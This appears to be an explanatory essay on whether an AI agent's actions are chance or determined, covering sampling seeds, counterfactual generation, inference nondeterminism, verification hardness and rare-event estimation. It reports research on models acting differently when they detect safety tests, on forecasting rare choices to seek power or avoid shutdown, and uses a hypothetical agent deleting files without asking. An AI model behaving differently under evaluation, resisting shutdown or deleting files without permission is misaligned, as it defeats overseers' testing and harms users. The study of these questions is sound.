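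Some researchers suspect that models have learned to act differently when the reasoning tag "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" is present, because published safety tests use it so often. In their study, the tag had a small effect in the most capable group of models. Evaluators can easily change a tag, but it is harder to remove every other sign of a test, particularly from scenarios that they have altered until a rare behaviour appears.

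## Whether the random seed and the hardware belong to the system

If the file-deleting agent's configuration consists of its weights, prompt and settings, the agent asks with probability 0.731 at temperature 1. If the configuration also includes the seed, the probability is 0 or 1. Incompatibilists hold fixed everything in the machine, including the seed, while most defenders of the 0.731 figure leave the seed out. Understanding what a seed does helps in judging between these views.

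### From a seed to a token

A pseudo-random generator stores a number, its state, and changes it by a fixed rule whenever the program needs a draw. The seed sets the starting state. A toy generator with only 16 states might use the rule

$$x_{n+1} = (5x_n + 3) \bmod 16, \qquad u_n = \frac{x_n}{16}$$

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16, and *u_n* is the draw. From a seed of 7, the rule gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the first draw is 0.375. The next six are 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875, 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.75. After 16 draws the state is 7 again and the sequence repeats. Each state comes up once per cycle, and 12 of the 16 give draws below 0.731. Over a full cycle of identical decisions the agent therefore asks 12 times, whatever the seed. With 1,024 states instead of 16, the same rule would make it ask in 749 of 1,024 decisions, or 73.1%. Real generators have vastly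 more states.

The draw depends on both the seed and how many draws the generator has already made. If the agent reaches the file at its seventh token, the toy generator supplies 0.75 and the agent deletes the file. Had its earlier text been one token shorter, the draw would have been 0.3125 and the agent would have asked. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) expect a run to repeat only if the seed and the sequence of draws already used are the same. A configuration "with the seed" has to contain the generator's current state.

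Software turns a random draw into a token by inverse transform sampling, adding up the tokens' probabilities in a fixed order until the running total exceeds the draw. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that looks up an order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks a question with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. The running totals are 0.637, 0.839, 0.981 and 1, so a draw of 0.80 makes the agent escalate.

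Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent's output in two ways. Before anyone sets the random number generator, the output is a sample from a distribution. Once the generator's state is fixed, along with the weights, text, settings and numerical environment, the output is a function of these inputs. They compare this to a simulation that uses random numbers, which people describe in terms of probability even though they can repeat any run exactly. Both descriptions are correct, so we can't decide which one describes the agent by asking which is correct.

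### Two causal models of one program

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for leaving the seed out. He wants to know what a language model would have written if its prompt had been different, and the answer depends on how one represents the sampler. On what he calls the literal reading, a language model is a deterministic causal model whose variables include the sampler's random draws, so the prompt and the draws together fix every token. On the idealised reading, the causal model omits the draws, and each token is a random variable with the distribution that the language model computes.

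The idealised reading makes questions about other prompts easy to answer. Suppose the model received prompt *x* and wrote *y*. The probability that it would have written *y\** if the prompt had been *x\** is

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

To find out what the model would do on a different prompt, one can run it on that prompt. The actual run provides no information about this, because each token depends on all the text before it, and a different prompt changes that text from the start.

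On the literal reading, the answer also depends on how the sampler uses its draws. Beckers shows this with a prompt and an output that can each take two values. Suppose the agent asks with probability 1/2 whether or not the prompt contains a warning. At least two deterministic models fit this behaviour.

| Draw | Model A, warning | Model A, no warning | Model B, warning | Model B, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
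| Below 0.5 | Asks | Deletes | Asks | Asks |
| 0.5 or above | Deletes | Asks | Deletes | Deletes |

Suppose the prompt contained a warning and the agent asked, which means the draw was below 0.5. Without the warning, the agent would have deleted the file according to model A and asked according to model B. The probability that it would have acted differently is therefore 1 on model A, 0 on model B and 1/2 on the idealised reading. We can't tell from ordinary runs which model is right, because both give the same rate of asking for each prompt. For the same reason, the disagreement doesn't affect the propensity of 1/2, only what we say about a single past run.

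Beckers's main argument for the idealised reading is that the literal one makes answers depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a model takes its seed from the time of execution, and someone runs it on Tuesday. On the literal reading, what it would most likely have written in response to another prompt can be entirely different from what it would have been had the model been run on Wednesday. Someone who asks about the prompt presumably doesn't care about the day. Beckers adds that computer scientists standardly interpret programs with random steps as distributions, ignoring how a machine produces the randomness. His reading also works for commercial models whose samplers outsiders can't inspect.

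These are good reasons to describe a language model by its distributions, much as List and Pivato describe a system at a coarse level, but they don't show that the distributions are chances. Beckers himself calls the reading idealised because, he says, almost all computers are deterministic machines. His appeal to people's intentions also doesn't always support leaving the seed out. For example, a developer who fixes the seed to repeat a failed test intends the draws to be part of what she is testing.

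### Reusing the noise

Two groups that Beckers criticises had already developed a method that keeps the randomness of the actual run. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, both use a sampler of the kind that adds random noise and takes the highest total:

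$$t = \arg\max_v \big(\log P(v) + U_v\big)$$

The noise values *U_v* are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random values. Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state at each token to recreate the noise later. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and infer noise values that could have produced it.

In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. When they change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the same random noise, the output continues with purple being the colour of lavender. With new noise, it might have continued with something unrelated.

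The method is counterfactually stable: if a change raises the probability of the token that was sampled by at least as large a factor as any other token's, the sampler will still pick that token. Suppose a warning would raise the file-deleting agent's score for asking from 2 to 3, and so its probability of asking from 0.731 to 0.881. If the agent asked without the warning, it would certainly have asked with it. If it deleted the file, it would have asked with probability (0.881 − 0.731)/0.269, or about 0.56. The idealised reading gives 0.881 in both cases. This is also the average of the two Gumbel figures, weighted by how often the agent asks and deletes without the warning.

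According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), the Gumbel method always increases the probability of the token the model actually produced. Beckers regards this as a bias that suits some purposes. It reduces the computation needed to compare several models, but makes it harder to explain an output by finding a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output. He also finds that the method changes probabilities in ways that stability doesn't require. In an example with three outcomes, the probabilities under the other prompt are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, but the method gives 0.35, 0 and 0.65, although nothing in the actual run favoured the third outcome.

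Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of noise would fit a model's behaviour equally well. They defend theirs as simple and cite as precedent that psychologists have modelled choices as noisy comparisons since the 1920s. A developer who wants to know how likely the agent is to ask on its next run doesn't need to settle this dispute, because all these methods give 0.731 with fresh noise.

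### Why a greedy agent can still vary

Greedy decoding uses no random draws, but its output for a fixed prompt often still varies because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions.

Suppose a machine rounds every result to three significant digits, and the score for asking is the sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −99. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets a score of 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101, and the score is 2. If deleting scores 1.5, the greedy agent deletes the file in the first case and asks in the second.

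Rounding errors are usually small, so they change which action scores highest only when the top two scores are nearly equal. If asking scores 2 and deleting scores 1, shifting the difference between them by 0.04 leaves asking ahead. If asking scores 1.52 and deleting scores 1.50, the same shift can put deleting ahead. The softmax probability of asking then falls only from 0.505 to 0.495, but the greedy agent's probability of asking falls from 1 to 0.

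Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the changing order of additions to changes in batch size. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the order depends partly on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. A more common explanation is that many processor cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable sequence. But on a typical server, the steps that compute a model's scores don't depend on which core finishes first, and repeating a calculation on the same data gives exactly the same result. Exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs again, but each user controls only her own request.

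An AI company asked Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City". The company's engineers then replaced the routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

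If only near-ties flip, the two continuations probably had fairly similar softmax probabilities, and the split of 992 to 8 reflects the mix of batch sizes during the test. The same weights could give a different split on a quieter or busier server. An evaluator who saw only the first set of answers might report that the greedy model has a 0.8% propensity to write "New York City", but that rate belongs to the model together with the server's traffic.

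Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two scores must be for batching to change the top token. They had a small model predict the next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts, first processing each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 points, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores had differed by less than 0.05, which was true of only 4.3% of all points. When they repeated the runs with each text alone, nothing changed.

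They also found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics, and they describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than noise. The paths can coincide. With texts of 512 tokens, batching did not change the gap between the top two scores at any batch size they tried, but with texts of 384 tokens and batches of 8, it changed the gap at about 54% of points. A developer who tested at 512 tokens would conclude that her agent was perfectly repeatable.

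Rare flips add up over a long output because each one changes the text the model continues from. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model solve mathematics problems, 53.8% of its answers differed somewhere in their text depending on whether the problems were processed singly or in batches. Training the model to separate its top two scores more widely reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

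Other fixes change the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's routines raised the time for a test job from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a widely used server program built on them. Besides batch size, the hidden variables include the type and number of processors, which can change greedy outputs, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). That paper proposes routines whose order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the calculation. Outputs can also change with precision, the number of digits used in the arithmetic. A method in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) brings outputs at different precisions closer together without guaranteeing that they match.

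For an agent that samples, these effects slightly change the 0.731 probability of asking itself. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore studies how token probabilities vary, as well as the text. The weights, prompt and settings determine the agent's probability of asking only up to a small rounding error, and the hardware and its workload determine the remaining digits.

### Whether this is indeterminism

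In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) make the much bolder claim that large language models are intrinsically indeterministic. They attribute this to rounding, the arbitrary order of execution in parallel computing, and chaotic dynamics that amplify tiny differences. They call such computation "mortal" because a run can't be repeated, and suggest that this may bring the models closer to living things and to real understanding.

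They are right that a user often can't repeat a run, but none of their three causes shows that the machine's complete state allows more than one continuation. Rounding follows exact rules, and chaos only makes a system hard to predict. The order of execution looks arbitrary to someone who can't see the other requests on the server, and the Feynman experiment suggests that those requests account for the variation. Even where cores do race each other, the letter provides no evidence that the machine's complete physical state doesn't determine which one finishes first.

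Karelin and colleagues also propose a test of lifelike complexity. A system passes only if its randomness is irreducible and plays a constructive role, so it fails if the randomness can be removed without affecting its behaviour. Replacing a few arithmetic routines removed the variation in the Feynman answers. Thinking Machines Lab didn't check whether the answers became worse, but nothing it reports suggests that the variation was useful. Karelin and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that deterministic methods are slower and may be impractical for the largest models. That is a reason to tolerate the variation, but it doesn't make the variation intrinsic.

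### Where seeds come from

Physical indeterminism is more likely to enter through the seed. Operating systems like Linux collect hard-to-predict details of the machine's activity, such as exactly when signals arrive from the keyboard, disks and network. They can mix these with the output of a circuit in the processor that amplifies electrical noise. The mixture seeds a generator inside the operating system, and other programs can get their own seeds from this generator.

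So physical noise often helps to fix an agent's draws. Whether that noise is a matter of chance depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is unsettled. The noise usually enters only when the system sets or refreshes a seed, after which the generator's rule determines every draw. It therefore plays a weaker role than in the learning agent that uses a physical random source for every hop.

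A program doesn't have to use this noise. Beckers lists other sources for the seed, including the time of execution, the processor time, another program, and a number that someone wrote into the code. If the seed is the starting time in milliseconds, the user who presses the key can't control the time that precisely, just as a croupier can't precisely control the spin of a roulette wheel. A number written into the code involves no physical noise. For an incompatibilist, whether an agent has a non-trivial propensity, and for how long, can therefore depend on a line of code unrelated to what the agent learned.

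### What learning the seed does to the 0.731

Suppose an engineer accepts the figure of 0.731, then reads the generator's state and finds that the draw will be 0.80. We can check whether this refutes the figure or leaves it correct but unnecessary for this prediction by asking which of her other beliefs she should change.

| What the engineer learns | Probability of asking in this run | Requests to expect in 1,000 other runs with fresh seeds |
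|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.731 | 731 |
| The draw is 0.80 | 0 | 731 |
| The temperature is 0.5, not 1 | 0.881 | 881 |

If she learns that the temperature is 0.5, she corrects a mistake about the agent's settings and revises her predictions for every run. The draw settles only this run and is no evidence about the threshold of 0.731. By this test, evidence about the seed bypasses that figure, which agrees with Gallow's verdict that such evidence is inadmissible.

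An incompatibilist can accept every number in the table and still argue, following Lewis, that the seed is admissible because it is a fact about the past. But Lewis's rule was only a generalisation about how past facts usually bear on outcomes. A stored random number is an unusual past fact, so an exception seems reasonable, although someone who already doubts that deterministic systems have chances will see no reason to make one.

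The time of the claim also matters. If a physically random process supplied the seed, reading the seed afterwards doesn't show that the figure of 0.731 was wrong before the process generated it. According to the incompatibilist, an engineer who reads the seed learns that the chance has since dropped to 0.

If someone says only that the agent might still ask, and means that everything in the machine's memory leaves open whether it will ask, the seed does make that claim false.

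A developer needs to know whether the seed will vary across the runs she wants to predict. Suppose she ships the agent to 1,000 users who all give it the same prompt. If each copy gets a fresh seed, she can expect about 269 deletions, with a standard deviation of 14. If every copy starts from a single seed written into the code, either all 1,000 users will lose the file or none will, unless rounding differences change what some copies do.

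## What can be predicted from a system's weights

An engineer with a copy of the file-deleting agent and its seed can run the copy to find out what the agent will do with a file, but each run covers only one prompt and one random draw. She may also want to know whether the agent would ever delete a file without asking, or in what share of situations it would. Answering these questions this way would take a vast number of runs, so it matters how many she could avoid by studying the weights.

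### Why no checker works for every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns the behaviour of programs that can use unlimited time and memory. It implies that no checker can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that a checker can still determine facts about how a program is built, such as whether its description has at most 100 states.

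The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a file without asking. For any program *P*, we can write a second program that runs *P* with no access to files and then, if *P* stops, deletes a file without asking. The second program deletes the file exactly when *P* stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

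A language model with a limit on the length of its prompts and outputs always stops, because its network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) says that whether such a network behaves as people want is decidable but intractable, meaning that some procedure always gives the right answer but takes too long to run in practice.

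Rice's theorem applies to an idealised agent that can take unlimited steps and write unlimited notes, because it could carry out any program by storing its intermediate results in them. A real agent has a finite disk, so without outside input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, an engineer could wait to see which happens, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so the wait could be far too long.

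*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program with no access to files clearly never deletes one. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) extends the theorem to reverse engineering, but this result, like the theorem, covers arbitrary systems with infinitely many states.

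A developer can sometimes build in the property she wants. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* describes a network whose output passes through a judge, a program that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. For the file-deleting agent, a few lines of code could block every deletion unless the agent had first asked permission. The developer would then know that the agent won't delete a file without asking, even though she couldn't predict what it will try to do. This works only for properties that a program can recognise in the output, and it would be much harder to write a judge that blocks misleading requests for permission.

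### Questions about every prompt

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Any practical method must therefore determine the answer for a huge number of prompts at once.

There is strong evidence that no method can do this quickly for every network. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a few such units can carry out logic:

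$$\text{not } x = 1 - x, \qquad x \text{ and } y = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad x \text{ or } y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

Suppose an agent deletes a file when "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*)" is true, where *x*, *y* and *z* are three features of the situation. We can easily check all eight combinations and find that four lead to deletion. But a network can also encode a formula with hundreds of features. The agent will delete a file in some situation only if some combination makes the formula true, and deciding whether there is one is the best-known NP-complete problem. A proposed combination is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one that makes the formula true or establishes that there is none. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

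Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). The paper also reports a 2026 result by Agarwal that checking any non-trivial alignment property over the full range of inputs is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem for feed-forward networks, and undecidable for systems that can run any program. The paper says that particular systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

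Finding the exact share of situations that lead to deletion is at least as hard, because it requires counting them, and the count also shows whether there are any. Leslie Valiant defined a class of such counting problems, called #P, in 1979. Counting the combinations that make a formula true is among the hardest problems in this class.

However, an evaluator rarely needs an exact count. If she tests 10,000 situations chosen at random, she can be 95% confident that the observed rate is within about one percentage point of the true one, no matter how complicated the network is. That is easily enough to distinguish a 73% rate from a 60% rate. Counting is hard only when small differences matter, as when distinguishing a rate of zero from one in 2³⁰⁰, which may require solving the NP-complete problem.

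Researchers also look for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a behaviour on their own. An engineer could study a circuit instead of the whole network if the two behaved the same way. But to be certain that they do, she again has to show that no input makes them disagree. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed many versions of the search for circuits in 2025 and found that many of them are intractable even for simple networks.

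Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two networks can also behave differently on some inputs without any efficient inspection revealing the difference.

### Computational irreducibility

These problems don't arise for a single prompt and seed, but the engineer may still want the answer sooner than a run would give it. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than carrying out its steps.

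Some processes that look irreducible have shortcuts. The toy generator with 16 states, which multiplies its state by 5, adds 3 and takes the remainder after division by 16, seems to require one step per draw. In fact, its state after *n* steps is

$$x_n = \left(5^n x_0 + 3 \cdot \frac{5^n - 1}{4}\right) \bmod 16$$

With a seed of 7, this gives a seventh state of 12 and a draw of 0.75, the same result as stepping through the sequence. Repeated squaring makes 5ⁿ quick to calculate, so an engineer could find the millionth draw of a larger generator of the same type with a few dozen multiplications.

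Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs given substantially more time can solve problems that no program can solve in the shorter time. So some calculations have no large shortcut. Proving this about a particular process is much harder. Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour by a fixed rule. Matthew Cook proved that one of them, Rule 110, can carry out any computation, so no procedure can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. No one had proved whether there is a shortcut for computing the central column of another, Rule 30, so Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 for settling the question.

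These results don't show that a trained agent is irreducible. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens before it reaches a file computes them one after another, and a change to any of them might affect what it does. But if it would ask for permission after almost any transcript, the engineer can predict the request without predicting the transcript. The frequency of an action can also be easy to predict when individual actions aren't. The logical inductor, for example, settles on a probability of 0.731 for draws it can't calculate in time.

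### How many clean runs it takes

A developer who can't prove that her agent never deletes without asking may try to show that it does so very rarely. If the probability of deletion is *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no deletions in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, she needs enough clean runs for this probability to fall to 5% at *p* = 10⁻⁶:

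$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

If one deletion occurs during the test, she needs about 4.7 million runs in total. Even a rate just below one in a million would lead to nearly 1,000 deletions in a billion tasks. The calculation assumes that the test situations come from the same distribution as the tasks users will bring.

The bound holds for every system, including one whose weights nobody can inspect. To improve on it, the developer needs to know more than whether a deletion occurred.

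### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways of getting more information from the same number of runs. They used three small trained language models with one, two and four layers. The models used greedy decoding, so the probability of a token was the share of randomly drawn prompts for which the model output that token. On the rate view, Wu and Hilton were estimating propensities under a stated reference distribution.

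They wrote eight such distributions, including random English words and Python code. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true frequencies, and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated these probabilities using only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the tokens even once.

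Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

Here *M(x)* is the model's output on prompt *x*, *t* is the target token, *p* is the original distribution and *q* is the new one. Suppose the file-deleting agent deletes without asking only when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. An evaluator could include the word in half of her test prompts and weight each deletion by 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. If 400 of 1,000 test prompts led to deletion, she would estimate the probability of deletion without asking, under the original distribution, as 8 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton's methods find useful changes to the prompt by calculating how each token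 affects the target token's score.

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the behaviour, so Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which uses a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from a prompt. Their main version takes the activations just before the final scores and splits each set into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the target token.

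They scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with

$$D(p, q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

This loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than ordinary sampling. The ranking probably reflects how easy it was to find suitable prompts. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the outputs as random.

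The test was easier than a real application in two respects. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve they fitted using the true probabilities of other target tokens. An evaluator of a new agent wouldn't have those probabilities. The outputs were also single tokens, whereas an agent may take a long series of actions before it deletes a file.

A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), breaks a rare event into a series of increasing score levels and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level, and a tenth of those that reach each level also reach the next, then one prompt in a million reaches the sixth. An evaluator can estimate each of these fractions from a modest number of samples if she can generate enough prompts at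 each level.

### Estimates without running the network

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton work, have since tried to calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it. For example, suppose a single unit multiplies two inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results and applies ReLU. If the inputs are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, their weighted sum follows it too, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by averaging the unit's outputs on 100 random input pairs would typically give an error of about 0.06.

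*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this calculation to whole networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The paper's method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, which include averages, covariances and higher-order numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, continuing through the network to the output.

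They proved that, for networks with random weights, a fixed depth and a large enough width *n*, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling, provided that accuracy is high enough. At a width of 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

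The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of exceeding that threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error of less than 30%. Ordinary sampling with the same computation would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

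But all these networks were untrained, with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures from the bell curve much more important, and the current algorithm doesn't track them.

Even tiny trained networks are difficult to predict from their weights. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents networks that have learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, the researchers worked out from the weights that it errs about once in 13,000 lists, very close to the rate they measured. They believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters. For one with 432, which is right 95.3% of the time, they identified what several units do but couldn't use this to estimate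 its accuracy well. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that methods based on weights can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a version that covers any architecture and degree of precision, but only on average over random instances. Even if the principle is true, it only compares an estimate with sampling that uses the same amount of compute, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone can verify what a network does on every input.

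### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Companies need estimates for models far too large for this kind of analysis. A model can have a small probability of misbehaving on a prompt even if it behaves well every time someone tries that prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. For a fixed output, it can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. The paper then examines how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

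Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large *n*,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in a test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 gives the file-deleting agent at least a 0.1% probability of deleting without asking, and one in 1,000 gives it at least a 1% probability. The left side has then fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold, one prompt in 10,000 will reach 4.6% and one in 100,000 will reach 12.9%. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts could therefore forecast a substantial risk that none of them displays.

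Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

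They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. When the harmful answer's probability never exceeded 0.5 for any prompt in the test set, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage was fairly small in these cases, where a developer most needs a forecast.

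*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates to calculate the probability that at least one prompt in a deployment will exceed a chosen level of risk. If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds that level, the probability that at least one of 20,000 independent prompts will exceed it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

All this assumes that future prompts resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, but always with prompts from the same source. They acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may start giving it new kinds of task. A forecast based on ordinary disk-cleaning requests could therefore fail to account for a prompt designed to make the agent delete files.

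### Predicting actions from internal states

An agent's activations can reveal something about its next action before it acts. The last layer's activations exactly determine the scores, so they also determine the 0.731 probability of asking at temperature 1. They don't determine the outcome of the random draw.

Predicting the action from activations many tokens earlier would be more useful, because it could warn a developer before the agent acts. Researchers often try to read information from activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on examples. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, for instance, trained one in 2023 to distinguish true statements from false ones. A probe that predicted deletions would need enough examples of deletion to learn from, and it might not work on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

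Researchers can also try to infer an agent's state from its other answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, is enough to predict what a model will do. This bears on List's claim that an agent's beliefs and goals explain its actions better than lower-level facts do, because that claim requires the agent to have fairly stable beliefs and goals.

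The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or which of two experimental conditions produced the higher average result. For each case, each model answered 16 separate prompts at temperature 1. In three, it estimated a probability, such as the chance that the patient has the disease. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions came with stated costs or betting odds.

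Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case gives the model a belief *z* between 0 and 1, and that the probability of choosing action *j* depends on it as follows:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1)}{1 - \Pr(a_j = 1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1 - z}$$

The ratio −*αⱼ*/*βⱼ* determines the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and *βⱼ* measures how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Suppose a model is equally likely to order a test or not when its belief is 1/3. If *βⱼ* is 2, it orders the test with probability 0.9 when its belief is 0.6 and with probability 0.2 when its belief is 0.2. If *βⱼ* is 6, these probabilities become 0.999 and 0.015, so the model acts almost as if it followed a strict threshold.

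They fitted the equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred the belief from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would get 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. For the most capable models, asking directly for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

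These results support List's view for capable models, at least in simple decisions about a single unknown fact. They don't show where the belief is in the weights, because the predictions rely entirely on other answers. They also cover only single decisions, while an agent that tidies a disk takes many actions in sequence.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The weights and the original prompt alone therefore don't determine a model's belief. Predicting what an agent will do from its beliefs also requires the text it has already written, which depends on earlier sampling.

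### Worst cases, trained networks and chance

Verification and counting are hard because some networks encode difficult logical problems. Training selects weights for their performance, so a trained agent may be much easier to analyse than those networks. Software solves many large instances of NP-complete problems in industry, although no known method is fast on all of them. A developer may therefore still be able to verify her own agent, but the hardness results show that she can't rely on a method just because it worked for other networks, especially if someone may have designed the weights to hide a behaviour.

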